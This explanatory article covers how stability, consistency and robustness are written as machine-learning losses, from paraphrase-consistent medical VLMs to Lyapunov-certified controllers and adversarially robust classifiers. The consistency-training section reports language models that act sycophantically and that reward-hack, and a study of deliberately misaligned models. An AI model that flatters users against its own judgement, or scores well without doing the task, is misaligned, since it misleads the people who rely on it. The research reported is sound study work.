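# Turning stability, robustness and coherence into machine learning losses and inference procedures

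## How a stability principle becomes a formula

A stability principle requires some property of a system to stay the same, or nearly the same, when something else changes. Control engineers have worked with such requirements for over a century. For example, a motor should return to its set speed after a jolt, and control theory defines exactly what counts as returning. Machine learning researchers now want similar behaviour from learned systems. An image classifier should give the same label to a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it, and a chatbot should give the same answer to a factual question however the user words it. The noise and the new wording are perturbations, the changes against which the system is meant to be stable.

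In the literature, robustness usually means stability when something damages or disturbs the input. Consistency is agreement among a model's outputs on related inputs or across repeated samples, and coherence is the absence of contradiction among a set of beliefs or probabilities. Training a model to have any of these properties requires a number to minimise, so someone has to decide how to compute that number from the verbal definition.

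### Training, losses and language models

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step runs the model on some examples, computes a single number that measures how bad the outputs were (the loss), and changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. To favour solutions with some further property, engineers add a second term, called a regulariser, to the main loss. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much the regulariser counts: total loss = main loss + λ × regulariser.

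A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The first and longest stage of training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, this material consists of prompts with example answers, and the loss falls as those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers in that field call the model a policy. After training, a program generates text by drawing a next token according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.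 An inference procedure is any computation added at this stage that leaves the model's weights unchanged, such as drawing ten answers and keeping the most common one.

Both kinds of fine-tuning score one prompt at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that this is why some faults persist. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with the user where its own answer would have differed. This can look reasonable in any single conversation and shows up only when someone compares two conversations. A stability principle is about such comparisons, so its formula has to involve more than one output.

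### Four choices

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a firm yes and the paraphrase "Is pleural fluid present?" with a weak no. Wording should not matter, but turning that principle into a formula requires choosing the perturbation, what must stay the same, how to measure differences, and which cases the requirement covers.

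The first step is to define the perturbation, in this case which rewordings of a question count. To collect pairs of questions for analysis, Sadanandan and Behzadan required a similarity score above 0.95 from a separate language model. That score is a surrogate, a computable quantity that stands in for sameness of meaning. The distinction matters because "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" resembles "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" but has the opposite correct answer. A method that treated the two as paraphrases would train an error into the model.

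Statisticians have met the same difficulty. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, define the stability of a data analysis by a target, a perturbation and a metric. For example, if an analysis selects important variables (the target), one can rerun it on many resampled versions of the data (the perturbation) and report how often it selects each variable (the metric). Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbations is subjective, and hold that a result is only as trustworthy as the justification for that choice. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), a later account of the framework, also ties the meaning of a "reasonable" perturbation to the problem. One such perturbation might be to use the UK's BioBank data in place of Japan's.

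The next choice is the target. For the X-ray questions, it could be the yes-or-no answer. The natural statistic is then the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes with the wording, which was 14.6% for MedGemma on 158 test questions. The target could also be the model's confidence, which Sadanandan and Behzadan track through the margin, the log-odds of yes against no. The margin can change a lot without crossing zero, which leaves the answer the same but would matter to a doctor who also reads the confidence.

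Then someone must pick a measure of difference. For probabilities a common one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which tells how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over the possible answers y.

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The margins for the two pleural questions, 8.75 and −0.625, correspond to 99.98% and 35% probabilities of yes. With the first wording as P and the second as Q, the divergence is about 1.05. With the roles swapped, it is about 5.05, because the divergence is large when Q gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under P. Sadanandan and Behzadan average the two directions so that neither wording serves as the reference.

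The remaining choice is coverage, or how many cases the property must hold for. If it must hold in every case, a program has to search for the worst perturbation, and being certain that it holds requires a certificate, which is a computed proof covering every case in a stated set. If it only has to hold on average, random perturbations are enough. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but overly conservative. Its own method requires the model to withstand most perturbations but allows it to fail on a small share. On standard sets of small images, this method needed considerably less computation than worst-case training. Many methods provide weaker coverage than any of these because they check only the cases they sampled. The MedGemma training used 500 pairs of questions,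 so stability on any other pair had to be tested afterwards.

### Where a principle can be enforced

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) give a similar list of choices implicit in every consistency method, but their last item is how consistency is enforced. There are more ways to enforce it than newcomers expect.

The least intrusive way to apply a stability principle is through the training data. An engineer adds reworded questions with the same correct answer and leaves the loss unchanged. A penalty instead changes the loss by adding λ times the disagreement between the model's answers to different wordings. Penalties are popular because they work with ordinary training methods, but they allow training to give up a little stability for a little accuracy, and the engineer sets that trade-off by guessing λ.

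A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted solution must meet, so it cannot be traded off against the other terms of the loss. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues for constraints because the choice of a penalty weight implicitly determines which problem is solved. In one of its experiments, no fixed weight in a sweep over six orders of magnitude produced the required level of the constraint. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached 84% accuracy at that level, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Unlike a penalty, a constraint sets a level in advance that can be checked after training.

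Projection means replacing an output or a model with the nearest one that meets a constraint. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5, the nearest pair that adds up to one is 0.6 and 0.4. The architecture, the fixed structure of the model, can also enforce a principle. A network that averages its scores for an image and its mirror image will treat the two alike whatever its weights, so training doesn't need to teach it this symmetry. An inference procedure can enforce a principle without retraining the model, for example by sampling several answers and discarding those that contradict each other. This requires extra computation at every use, and the underlying model remains as inconsistent as before.

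### A general consistency objective

Pres and colleagues propose one formula for a wide range of these demands. They take a group of related inputs x₁, …, xₙ, draw an output yᵢ from the model for each, and score the whole group with a consistency function φ. In its simplest version, φ checks a rule of the form "if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S", and returns 0 when the rule holds and −1 when it fails. For paraphrases, R holds when the inputs mean the same thing, and S holds when the outputs give the same answer. For factual consistency, R might hold when two statements contradict each other, and S when the model gives opposite verdicts on them. The objective is the average score, E[φ], which with this scoring equals minus the violation rate.

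The consistency score joins an ordinary training loss L in one of three ways. Written as quantities to minimise, they are:

- Hard constraint: minimise L subject to E[φ] = 0.
- Soft penalty: minimise L − λE[φ].
- Posterior regularisation: minimise L + min KL(q‖p), where p is the model's distribution over outputs and q ranges over all distributions that satisfy the rule.

A rule that returns only 0 or −1 gives training no gradient to follow, so Pres and colleagues expect people to impose hard constraints at inference, by discarding samples that break the rule. The soft penalty suits reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. Posterior regularisation uses a projection to find the distribution nearest to the model that satisfies the rule, then moves the model towards it. In practice, most researchers do one round of this by sampling answers from the model, keeping the groups that pass the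 consistency check, and fine-tuning on those.

The framework is useful mainly because it separates the goal from the training method. Someone who has written R and S for paraphrases can reuse the same training program for another relation. The framework does not make R and S easy to write, however. Pres and colleagues answer that judging whether two responses agree is much easier than producing consistent responses, and that a language model can do the judging. This is plausible for paraphrases of a factual question, but less so when people disagree about which differences should matter.

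### Trivial solutions

Many stability principles are invariances, meaning that for some change g, the output f(g(x)) should equal f(x) for all x. A function that always returns the same output satisfies every such invariance, but this trivial solution defeats the purpose. Some relations are harder to satisfy this way. For example, a model that answers "true" to everything breaks the rule that contradictory statements must receive opposite verdicts. But Pres and colleagues warn of subtler cases, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything definite enough to contradict.

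Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma on the KL term alone, expecting that a model trained to answer paraphrases consistently would settle on the right answer. After one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every X-ray question. The divergence between paraphrases was close to zero, but accuracy had dropped from 84% to about 50%, the share of test questions whose correct answer was yes. The loss had no term tying answers to the image, and giving the same answer every time was an easier way to reduce the divergence than learning the correct answers.

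*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several recent reports of similar results, in which language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves drifted to an empty consensus or to whatever answer they already favoured.

Pres and colleagues recommend either training for consistency and the ordinary objective together, or refining a trained model for consistency while a regulariser limits how far it drifts from its starting point. Sadanandan and Behzadan used the first approach, adding an equally weighted term that penalised wrong answers. The flip rate then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy ended at 82.3%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance on 158 questions. On a Spanish set of X-rays not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. However, the accuracy term needs questions with known answers, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it can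 work without them.

When the correct answers are unknown, a model can also be consistent and varied in its output but still wrong. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. These methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, but made sycophancy worse. Their explanation is that pressure to be consistent tends to weaken brittle habits and may strengthen stable ones, whether good or bad.

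Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training constantly treats the loss as a target, because it favors any change in the weights that lowers the loss, whether or not the change serves the purpose behind it.

### A worked example: two frames of video

Adding the ordinary objective does not settle the matter, because the penalty weight still decides which term wins. A small case makes this exact. Suppose a model must predict the brightness of one pixel in two successive frames, and the true values are 0 and 1. Call the predictions a and b, and let the loss be

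|a| + |b − 1| + λ|b − a|.

The first two terms measure error and the last one measures flicker. The true answer, a = 0 and b = 1, has no error and a loss of λ. A constant prediction, a = b = c with c between 0 and 1, has no flicker and a loss of c + (1 − c) = 1. The true answer therefore has the lowest loss when λ is below 1, but every one of these constant predictions has a lower loss when λ is above 1. The best prediction changes abruptly, from exactly correct at λ = 0.99 to constant at λ = 1.01.

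In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) work out the same question for videos of any length. They start from the problem that networks trained on single images produce flickering predictions when applied to video frame by frame, especially when rain, noise or compression disturbs the frames. Their loss adds up the error in every frame and λ times the difference between each pair of neighbouring predictions. They derive two bounds from this loss.

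If λ is below 1/2, the true sequence is the unique best prediction. If the prediction for any frame in the middle of the clip is off by a distance d, correcting it reduces the error by d. The differences to the two neighbouring frames can each grow by at most d, which adds at most 2λd, and that is less than d. A frame at either end has only one neighbour, so λ < 1 is enough there, which is why the threshold in the two-frame example is 1.

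The other bound concerns collapse, where every later prediction in a clip repeats the first. Suppose the clip has τ frames and the first prediction is fixed. If some later predictions are then changed, the largest change being d, the total error falls by at most (τ − 1)d, while flicker adds at least λd. When λ exceeds τ − 1, the added flicker outweighs any reduction in error, so repeating the first prediction is best whatever happens in the scene. For two frames, this bound is again 1. For λ between 1/2 and τ − 1, the proofs don't establish which prediction is best, and Dutson and colleagues advise keeping λ below 1/2.

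Both results require the distance to be a norm, such as the absolute value or ordinary Euclidean length. Squared error, a very common choice, is not a norm. Squaring the three terms in the two-frame example makes the best predictions differ by 1/(1 + 2λ) instead of 1, so any positive weight moves them away from the truth. For example, a weight of 0.5 gives predictions of 0.25 and 0.75.

To test the loss, Dutson and colleagues left the image networks' weights unchanged and inserted small stabiliser modules. Each one keeps a running average, in which the new stabilised value is β times the current value plus (1 − β) times the previous stabilised value. In the better versions, a small controller network predicts β from the current and previous frames, so that smoothing can vary with the scene. This design makes collapse very easy to reach, since setting β to zero freezes the output permanently.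 With eight-frame clips and λ = 8, above the collapse bound of 7, the output did freeze, and measured frame-to-frame change fell below 0.001.

At smaller weights, the results were mostly good. On an image-enhancement task, the best stabiliser cut flicker by up to about 35% and still gave better pictures than the original network. Simpler stabilisers, which apply the same averaging whatever the frame contains, lost quality as they gained stability. This trade-off is consistent with the 1/2 bound, which guarantees only that a perfect model has no incentive to blur, because these stabilisers could not be perfect.

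The table gives some results from Dutson and colleagues at λ = 0.2 on disturbed video. Quality is peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better), and instability is the summed difference between neighbouring outputs.

| Task and disturbance | Quality, original | Quality, stabilised | Instability, original | Instability, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement, missing patches | 17.43 | 31.39 | 164.6 | 30.36 |
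| Denoising, JPEG compression | 29.01 | 32.19 | 39.71 | 20.49 |
| Denoising, missing frames | 33.42 | 27.34 | 113.5 | 20.56 |
| Denoising, rain | 21.43 | 28.63 | 151.76 | 57.88 |

Dutson and colleagues respond to the awkward result for missing frames by arguing that an average over frames hides how jarring a blank frame is to watch. This is fair, but it also means that their quality measure did not match their purpose. In depth estimation, where the network judges how far away things are, flicker fell under all five disturbances tested, but relative error rose under three of them. For rain, retraining the whole network without stabilisers gave sharper images (32.19 decibels) but more flicker (70.84) than using stabilisers alone. Doing both gave 32.61 decibels and a flicker score of 58.30.

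The frozen clips at λ = 8 had almost no flicker, so they scored better on the stability term than the output of every useful model in the study. Before training, anyone who proposes a stability formula can look for outputs that satisfy the formula but violate the principle.

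## Lyapunov losses for controllers that must return to a set point

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a machine and chooses an action, such as how much torque a motor should apply. Often it must bring the machine back to a set point, such as a drone hovering level or a pendulum balanced upright. Control theory has a theorem for proving that a controller does this, and the theorem determines what the loss should measure. However, the obvious loss is weaker than the theorem, and researchers have had to add many other techniques to make up the difference.

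### Stability and falling energy

Let x be the list of numbers that describes the machine's state, measured from the set point, so that the set point is x = 0. For a pendulum, x holds the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics dx/dt = f(x) give how fast the state changes, including the effect of the controller's action.

The set point is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the set point stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to the set point. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push makes it swing forever. With friction, the pendulum comes back to rest, so it is asymptotically stable.

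Checking this definition directly would mean solving the equations of motion for every possible start, which is rarely feasible. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way round the problem in 1892. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy until it rests at the bottom, and Lyapunov's theorem accepts any function V that behaves like this energy:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
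- dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state.

Here ∇V lists the slopes of V in each direction, and its dot product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If such a V exists, the set point is asymptotically stable. The theorem is useful because each condition can be checked one state at a time, without computing a path.

Most nonlinear systems return to the set point only from some starting states, which make up the region of attraction. A pendulum with a weak motor may recover from a small tilt but fall over after a large one. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) gives the standard way to estimate this region from V, which is to take all the states with V(x) ≤ c for a chosen level c. If this set is closed and bounded and V falls everywhere in it except at 0, the system returns from every state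 in the set. A path cannot leave the set because V would have to rise above c on the way out.

### The Lyapunov risk

Engineers long searched for V among quadratic functions and other polynomials, which fit many systems badly. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use a neural network for V and train it together with the controller. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, adds up violations of the three conditions:

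(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

The states x₁, …, x_N are random samples from the domain of interest. The first term in the brackets is positive wherever V is negative, and the second is positive wherever V rises along the motion. The last term penalises any nonzero value of V at the set point.

Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so do some functions that are not Lyapunov functions. One example is V = 0, because the risk replaces the theorem's strict inequalities with terms that are zero at equality. The bigger gap is that the theorem concerns every state, while the risk is an average over N of them. Chang and colleagues first write the problem in terms of the worst state in the domain, then train on the average because finding the worst state at every step would take too much computation.

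A system with one variable shows the consequence. Let dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative only when x lies between −1 and 1 and is not 0. If all the samples come from |x| below 0.9, the Lyapunov risk is exactly zero. Yet a start at 1.1 moves outwards, at an initial rate of 0.231, and reaches infinity after about 0.88 units of time.

Here it is easy to see that the conditions fail beyond the sampled range. With more variables, they can also fail between the samples. If they fail on one-thousandth of the domain, 500 random samples will all miss the failure about 61% of the time.

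The example also shows why it helps to train the controller along with V. Adding a control force of −3x changes the dynamics to −4x + x³. V = x² then falls whenever 0 < |x| < 2, so the same V certifies a region twice as wide.

### Searching for counterexamples

To cover the states that sampling misses, Chang and colleagues add a falsifier, a program that searches for states where the conditions fail. Their falsifier uses dReal, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers, to search for a state where V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. If dReal reports that no such state exists, that result is a proof. Otherwise it returns a state that breaks a condition or comes within a small tolerance of breaking one. The training program adds this state to its samples and resumes training, and the cycle repeats until dReal reports that none exists. States that only come close to breaking a condition do no harm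 because they are just extra training samples.

The solver would reject V = 0, but the loss at the states it returned would still be zero, so training would not change V. Chang and colleagues have an optional term that ties the growth of V to distance from the set point. They added it to enlarge the region of attraction, but it also rules out V = 0.

On the inverted pendulum, which the controller must balance upright, the method found a V that provably meets the conditions out to a distance of 6 from the set point. An established polynomial method certified an ellipse of only 1.75 by 1.2. Across their test problems, Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. For two of the harder problems, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so those proofs are a little weaker than the theorem.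 The search also slows as systems grow, taking over 700 times as long for a two-link pendulum with four state variables as for the single pendulum with two.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, argue that this approach is also too strict. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box around the set point, but guaranteed a return only from the largest level set of V that fitted inside the box. States in the rest of the box had to satisfy the condition even though the guarantee didn't cover them. In one of their examples, with two variables and V equal to the squared distance from the set point, the system returns from every starting point in a square, but the older procedure certifies only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area.

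Yang and colleagues' condition applies to systems that move in time steps. Every state in the box must either have V at or above a threshold ρ, which puts it outside the claimed region, or lead to a next state that stays in the box and has a V smaller by at least a fixed fraction κ. During training, they also replace the slow solver with a faster gradient search for states that violate the condition. Because this search can miss some violations, they use a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, for the proof after training.

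### Training on provable bounds

A verifier like α,β-CROWN computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole region instead of testing states one by one. If the bound is at or below zero, no state in the region violates the condition. The bound is usually too loose on a large region, so the verifier splits the region into pieces and computes a bound for each, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

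The one-variable system is simple enough to do this by hand. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative everywhere. A crude method bounds the two terms separately, so it combines the largest value of −2x², which occurs at 0.5, with the largest value of 2x⁴, which occurs at 0.9. The total is 0.81, and the proof fails even though the condition holds. Splitting repairs it:

| Interval of x | Upper bound on dV/dt | Outcome |
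|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.02 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.33 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.16 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.24 | proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.13 | proved |

The pieces have to be smaller near 0.9, where the condition comes closer to failing. This crude bound always fails on an interval that contains 0, because the largest value of −2x² there is 0 while the largest value of 2x⁴ is positive. Practical verifiers are also less reliable close to the set point, where V and its rate of change are both tiny. Chang and colleagues leave a small ball around the set point out of their proofs, so they prove that the system returns to that ball but not that it returns to the set point itself. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos analyse the ball separately and build a quadratic part into V that guarantees V falls there.

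Two controllers can both be free of counterexamples and still differ greatly in how many pieces the verifier needs. Training on individual bad states does not address this difference. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the verifier's bound into the loss. Each training example in its method, CT-BaB, is a region of states, and the main part of the loss is the provable upper bound on the violation in that region. This is possible because the bound is differentiable in the network's weights. A smaller term penalises the worst single state that a gradient search can find, which removes obvious counterexamples early.

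Training begins with a coarse grid of regions covering the whole box. After each pass, the program halves every region whose bound is still positive, cutting along whichever variable lowers the loss most. For a drone moving in a vertical plane (the "2D quadrotor"), the number of regions grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. By the end of training, 95.6% of them had passed. α,β-CROWN then started from these regions and split the rest further until it had proved the condition for all of them.

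Shi and colleagues compare CT-BaB with the controllers of Yang and colleagues, which had the best earlier results. A state-feedback controller receives the full state, while an output-feedback controller receives only some measurements and must estimate the rest, so its proof must also cover estimation errors. The table gives region size as a volume in the units of each system's state variables, so sizes are comparable only within a row.

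| System | Verification, Yang and colleagues | Verification, CT-BaB | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239.04 | 505.4 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.27 | 20.79 |
| 2D quadrotor, state feedback | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

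For the quadrotor, the certified region is about 16 times larger with state feedback and 164 times larger with output feedback. These are ratios of volume in six and eight dimensions, so if the regions grew equally in all directions, they became only about 60% and 90% wider. They fill about 1% and 0.1% of the boxes that Shi and colleagues searched, compared with 88% for the pendulum. Part of that difference is geometric, because a rounded shape fills little of a box in many dimensions.

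The speed of verification depends heavily on reusing the regions from training. Without them, verification took 144 seconds with state feedback and had not finished after 12 hours with output feedback. Training often takes longer than with the earlier method, although the total time was lower on the output-feedback quadrotor, the hardest case.

Other verifiers have since been tested on the same kind of problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 80 questions about whether a quadrotor controller trained with CT-BaB satisfies the Lyapunov condition for all states with V between two given levels. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a newer tool from Stony Brook University, each answered all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The other eleven tools in the competition proved none of the statements,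 although NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. Agate received eight penalties for wrong answers. The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed the benchmark, so its score is weak evidence of progress, but Vibecheck's perfect score shows that another program can solve the same problems.

### Making stability part of the model

An engineer can avoid both the search and the proof when the network is learning the dynamics themselves. Suppose the engineer has recordings of a pendulum that always settles and wants a network to predict its motion. An ordinary network may fit the recordings and still predict that the pendulum speeds up for ever from a state that is not in them.

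Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train one network f̂ for the motion and another for V. At every state they project f̂ onto the set of velocities that make V fall fast enough:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

If V already falls at a rate of at least αV, the maximum is zero and f̂ is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough velocity in the uphill direction of V to make V fall at the rate αV.

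The formula divides by the slope of V, so V must not be flat anywhere except at the set point. Manek and Kolter ensure this by building V from a network that is convex in its input, which rules out extra local minima, and adding a small multiple of ‖x‖². The resulting model is stable from every starting state, whatever its weights. On simulated chains of eight pendulums, an ordinary network's prediction error kept growing over time, while the stable model's error shrank towards the end as both the real and the predicted chain came to rest.

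For dx/dt = −x + x³, with V = x² and α = 1, the projection leaves the velocity unchanged for |x| up to about 0.71 and alters it beyond that. At x = 1.1, it replaces the outward velocity of 0.231 with an inward velocity of 0.55. The new model is stable everywhere, but the system it was meant to describe still diverges when it starts at x = 1.1. The projection therefore suits data from a system that does settle. It cannot stabilise a known machine, because the engineer can change the controller's output but not the laws of motion. Manek and Kolter say explicitly that learning a stable model, the problem they address, is the simpler one.

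### Vanishing regions and collapsed encodings

The condition used by Yang and colleagues and in CT-BaB applies only where V is below ρ, so training can satisfy it by making V large almost everywhere. In the one-variable example with ρ = 1, V = x² certifies all |x| below 1, while V = 1000x² certifies only |x| below about 0.03. Both proofs are valid, but the second covers too small a region to be of much use.

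CT-BaB adds a loss term to keep the region where V is below ρ from vanishing. At each step, it samples random states from the box and penalises high values of V if the share of states with V below ρ is under a chosen target. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos instead make the size of the region the whole loss. They lay a grid over the domain and count a grid point as certified only if V falls there and at every grid point with an equal or lower V. The loss is minus this count, smoothed so that it can be used for training. A vanishing region therefore gets the worst possible loss, and no penalty weight is needed to balance separate conditions. Because the count covers only grid points, they check the finished V with dReal.

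A different trivial solution arises when the system has several acceptable resting places. For example, a robot arm that can pick up a box by either of two handles should settle at whichever handle suits its starting position. *Multi-CONDOR* (Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero et al., 2026) teaches an arm such motions from human demonstrations. An encoder network maps each arm position to a point in an abstract space, where the designers define simple reference dynamics with one attractor per goal. A matching loss compares the arm's encoded path with the path the reference dynamics would take from the same start. If the two match exactly and the encoder keeps the goals properly separated, the arm converges as the reference system does.

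The matching loss also has a perfect score for an encoder that sends every position to the same attractor. The reference path then stays put, the encoded path stays put, and the two agree whatever the arm does. Di Marzo and colleagues block this with a separation loss:

max(0, m − ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖)²

Here yₜ and yₜ₋₁ are the encodings of successive positions, and m is a small margin, 0.033 in the experiments. A collapsed encoder maps both positions to the same point and receives the full penalty. A correct encoder also receives it once the arm has stopped at the goal, because successive positions should then coincide. The margin is kept small to limit this unwanted penalty.

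In simulated tasks, a network trained only to imitate the demonstrations ended away from every goal in 17% of test starts with two goals and 37% with three. The full method reduced both figures to zero but imitated the demonstrations somewhat less accurately. These experiments removed the matching and separation losses together, along with a further loss that keeps the goals apart, so they do not measure how much the separation loss contributes alone. The zeros were measured on 256 starts spread across each workspace and do not prove that every start leads to a goal. Di Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs exact matching, which training only encourages.

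### What a proof leaves out

A certificate for a controller applies to the equations that the engineer wrote down. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, and small errors in them can matter near the edge of the region. If the true system in the running example is dx/dt = −0.8x + x³, with a pull towards zero one-fifth weaker than assumed, then starts with |x| above about 0.894 diverge. A proof that covered every |x| up to 0.9 under the assumed equation would still be valid for that equation, but some of the starts it covered would diverge on the real machine. The competition benchmark adds another gap of this kind. To make the problem easier for verifiers, it replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them, so the 68 proofs apply to that network rather than to the original equations.

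The definition of asymptotic stability also allows large excursions. Take two variables with dx/dt = −x + 20y and dy/dt = −y. Both return to zero from any start, but from x = 0 and y = 1, x climbs to about 7.4 before it comes back. An excursion like that could make a drone hit a wall. Chang and colleagues note that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not rule this out. A certified level set limits the excursion because the state can never leave the set once inside, so an engineer can check whether the set contains anything the machine might hit. The bound that Manek and Kolter prove on the distance from the set point also allows large excursions, because it decays exponentially from a multiple of the initial distance, and that multiple may be far above one.

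All these proofs are for small systems. The largest system in the CT-BaB experiments has eight state variables, and Shi and colleagues say the main limitation of their method and its predecessors is that they are restricted to low-dimensional systems. The computation needed to cut a box into pieces grows rapidly with each added variable.

### A classifier that settles on its answer

Some neural networks are dynamical systems. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) turns an image into an initial internal state η, evolves that state from time 0 to time 1 according to learned dynamics, and reads a label from the final state. Standard training penalises only a wrong final label, so the state can follow an erratic path, and a small change to the initial state may lead to a very different path.

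Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, treat the correct label as the set point. They don't have to search for V, because the classification loss already behaves like an energy: it is zero when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. (The usual loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, so they subtract a tiny constant and cut it off at zero.) At each internal state, the training loss is

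max(0, ∂V/∂η · f(η, x, t) + κV(η)),

where x is now the image and f gives the velocity of η. This is the second term of the Lyapunov risk with a required speed added, since V must fall at a rate of at least κV. If the loss is zero at all internal states and times for a training image, its classification error at time t is at most e^(−κt) times its initial value.

Training for this guarantee takes less computation than ordinary neural ODE training because the condition is local. The program can sample internal states and check the direction of motion at each, without computing whole paths. In image-classification tests, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than standard training, and faster convergence, so stopping the computation early preserves accuracy. They also find that LyaNet can improve resistance to deliberately altered images, although the loss has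 no term for such images.

Like the Lyapunov risk, LyaNet checks its condition only at sampled states, so training can miss internal states where the condition fails, and LyaNet has no falsifier to look for them. A hovering drone's set point is also the same on every flight, whereas the classifier's set point depends on the correct label. For a new image that label is unknown, so V is unknown too, and the network may converge quickly and smoothly to the wrong answer.

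## Image classifiers that withstand small input changes

A change to a photograph that no person would notice should not change the label a classifier gives it. Ordinary classifiers violate this principle. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested under attack, includes one ordinary network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of a standard set of test photographs correctly, but an attacker who may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range can make it mislabel essentially all of them. Researchers call an image altered to cause such an error an adversarial example.

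### The ball around an image

No program can check whether a person would notice a change, so the formal version needs a surrogate. An image becomes a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker may add any change δ whose size is at most ε. The resulting set of images is a ball of radius ε around x, and its shape depends on the norm that measures size:

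- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means each colour value can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these values, and changing them all by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The ℓ2 ball also includes changes that are outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as changing a single value by half its full range. A model trained for one ball therefore has no guarantee on the other.

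Here the stability principle is f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in the ball. A classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies it, so researchers report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly for every δ in the ball. Nobody can check every δ for a large network, so testers run an attack that searches the ball for a mistake and count the images for which it finds none. The result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more mistakes.

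### The worst change for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the worst change exactly. Let the score be w·x + b, and let the true label y be +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Within an ℓ∞ ball the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and the most harmful choice has size ε and the sign that makes its term negative. Each input then costs ε|wᵢ|, so

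worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε Σ|wᵢ|.

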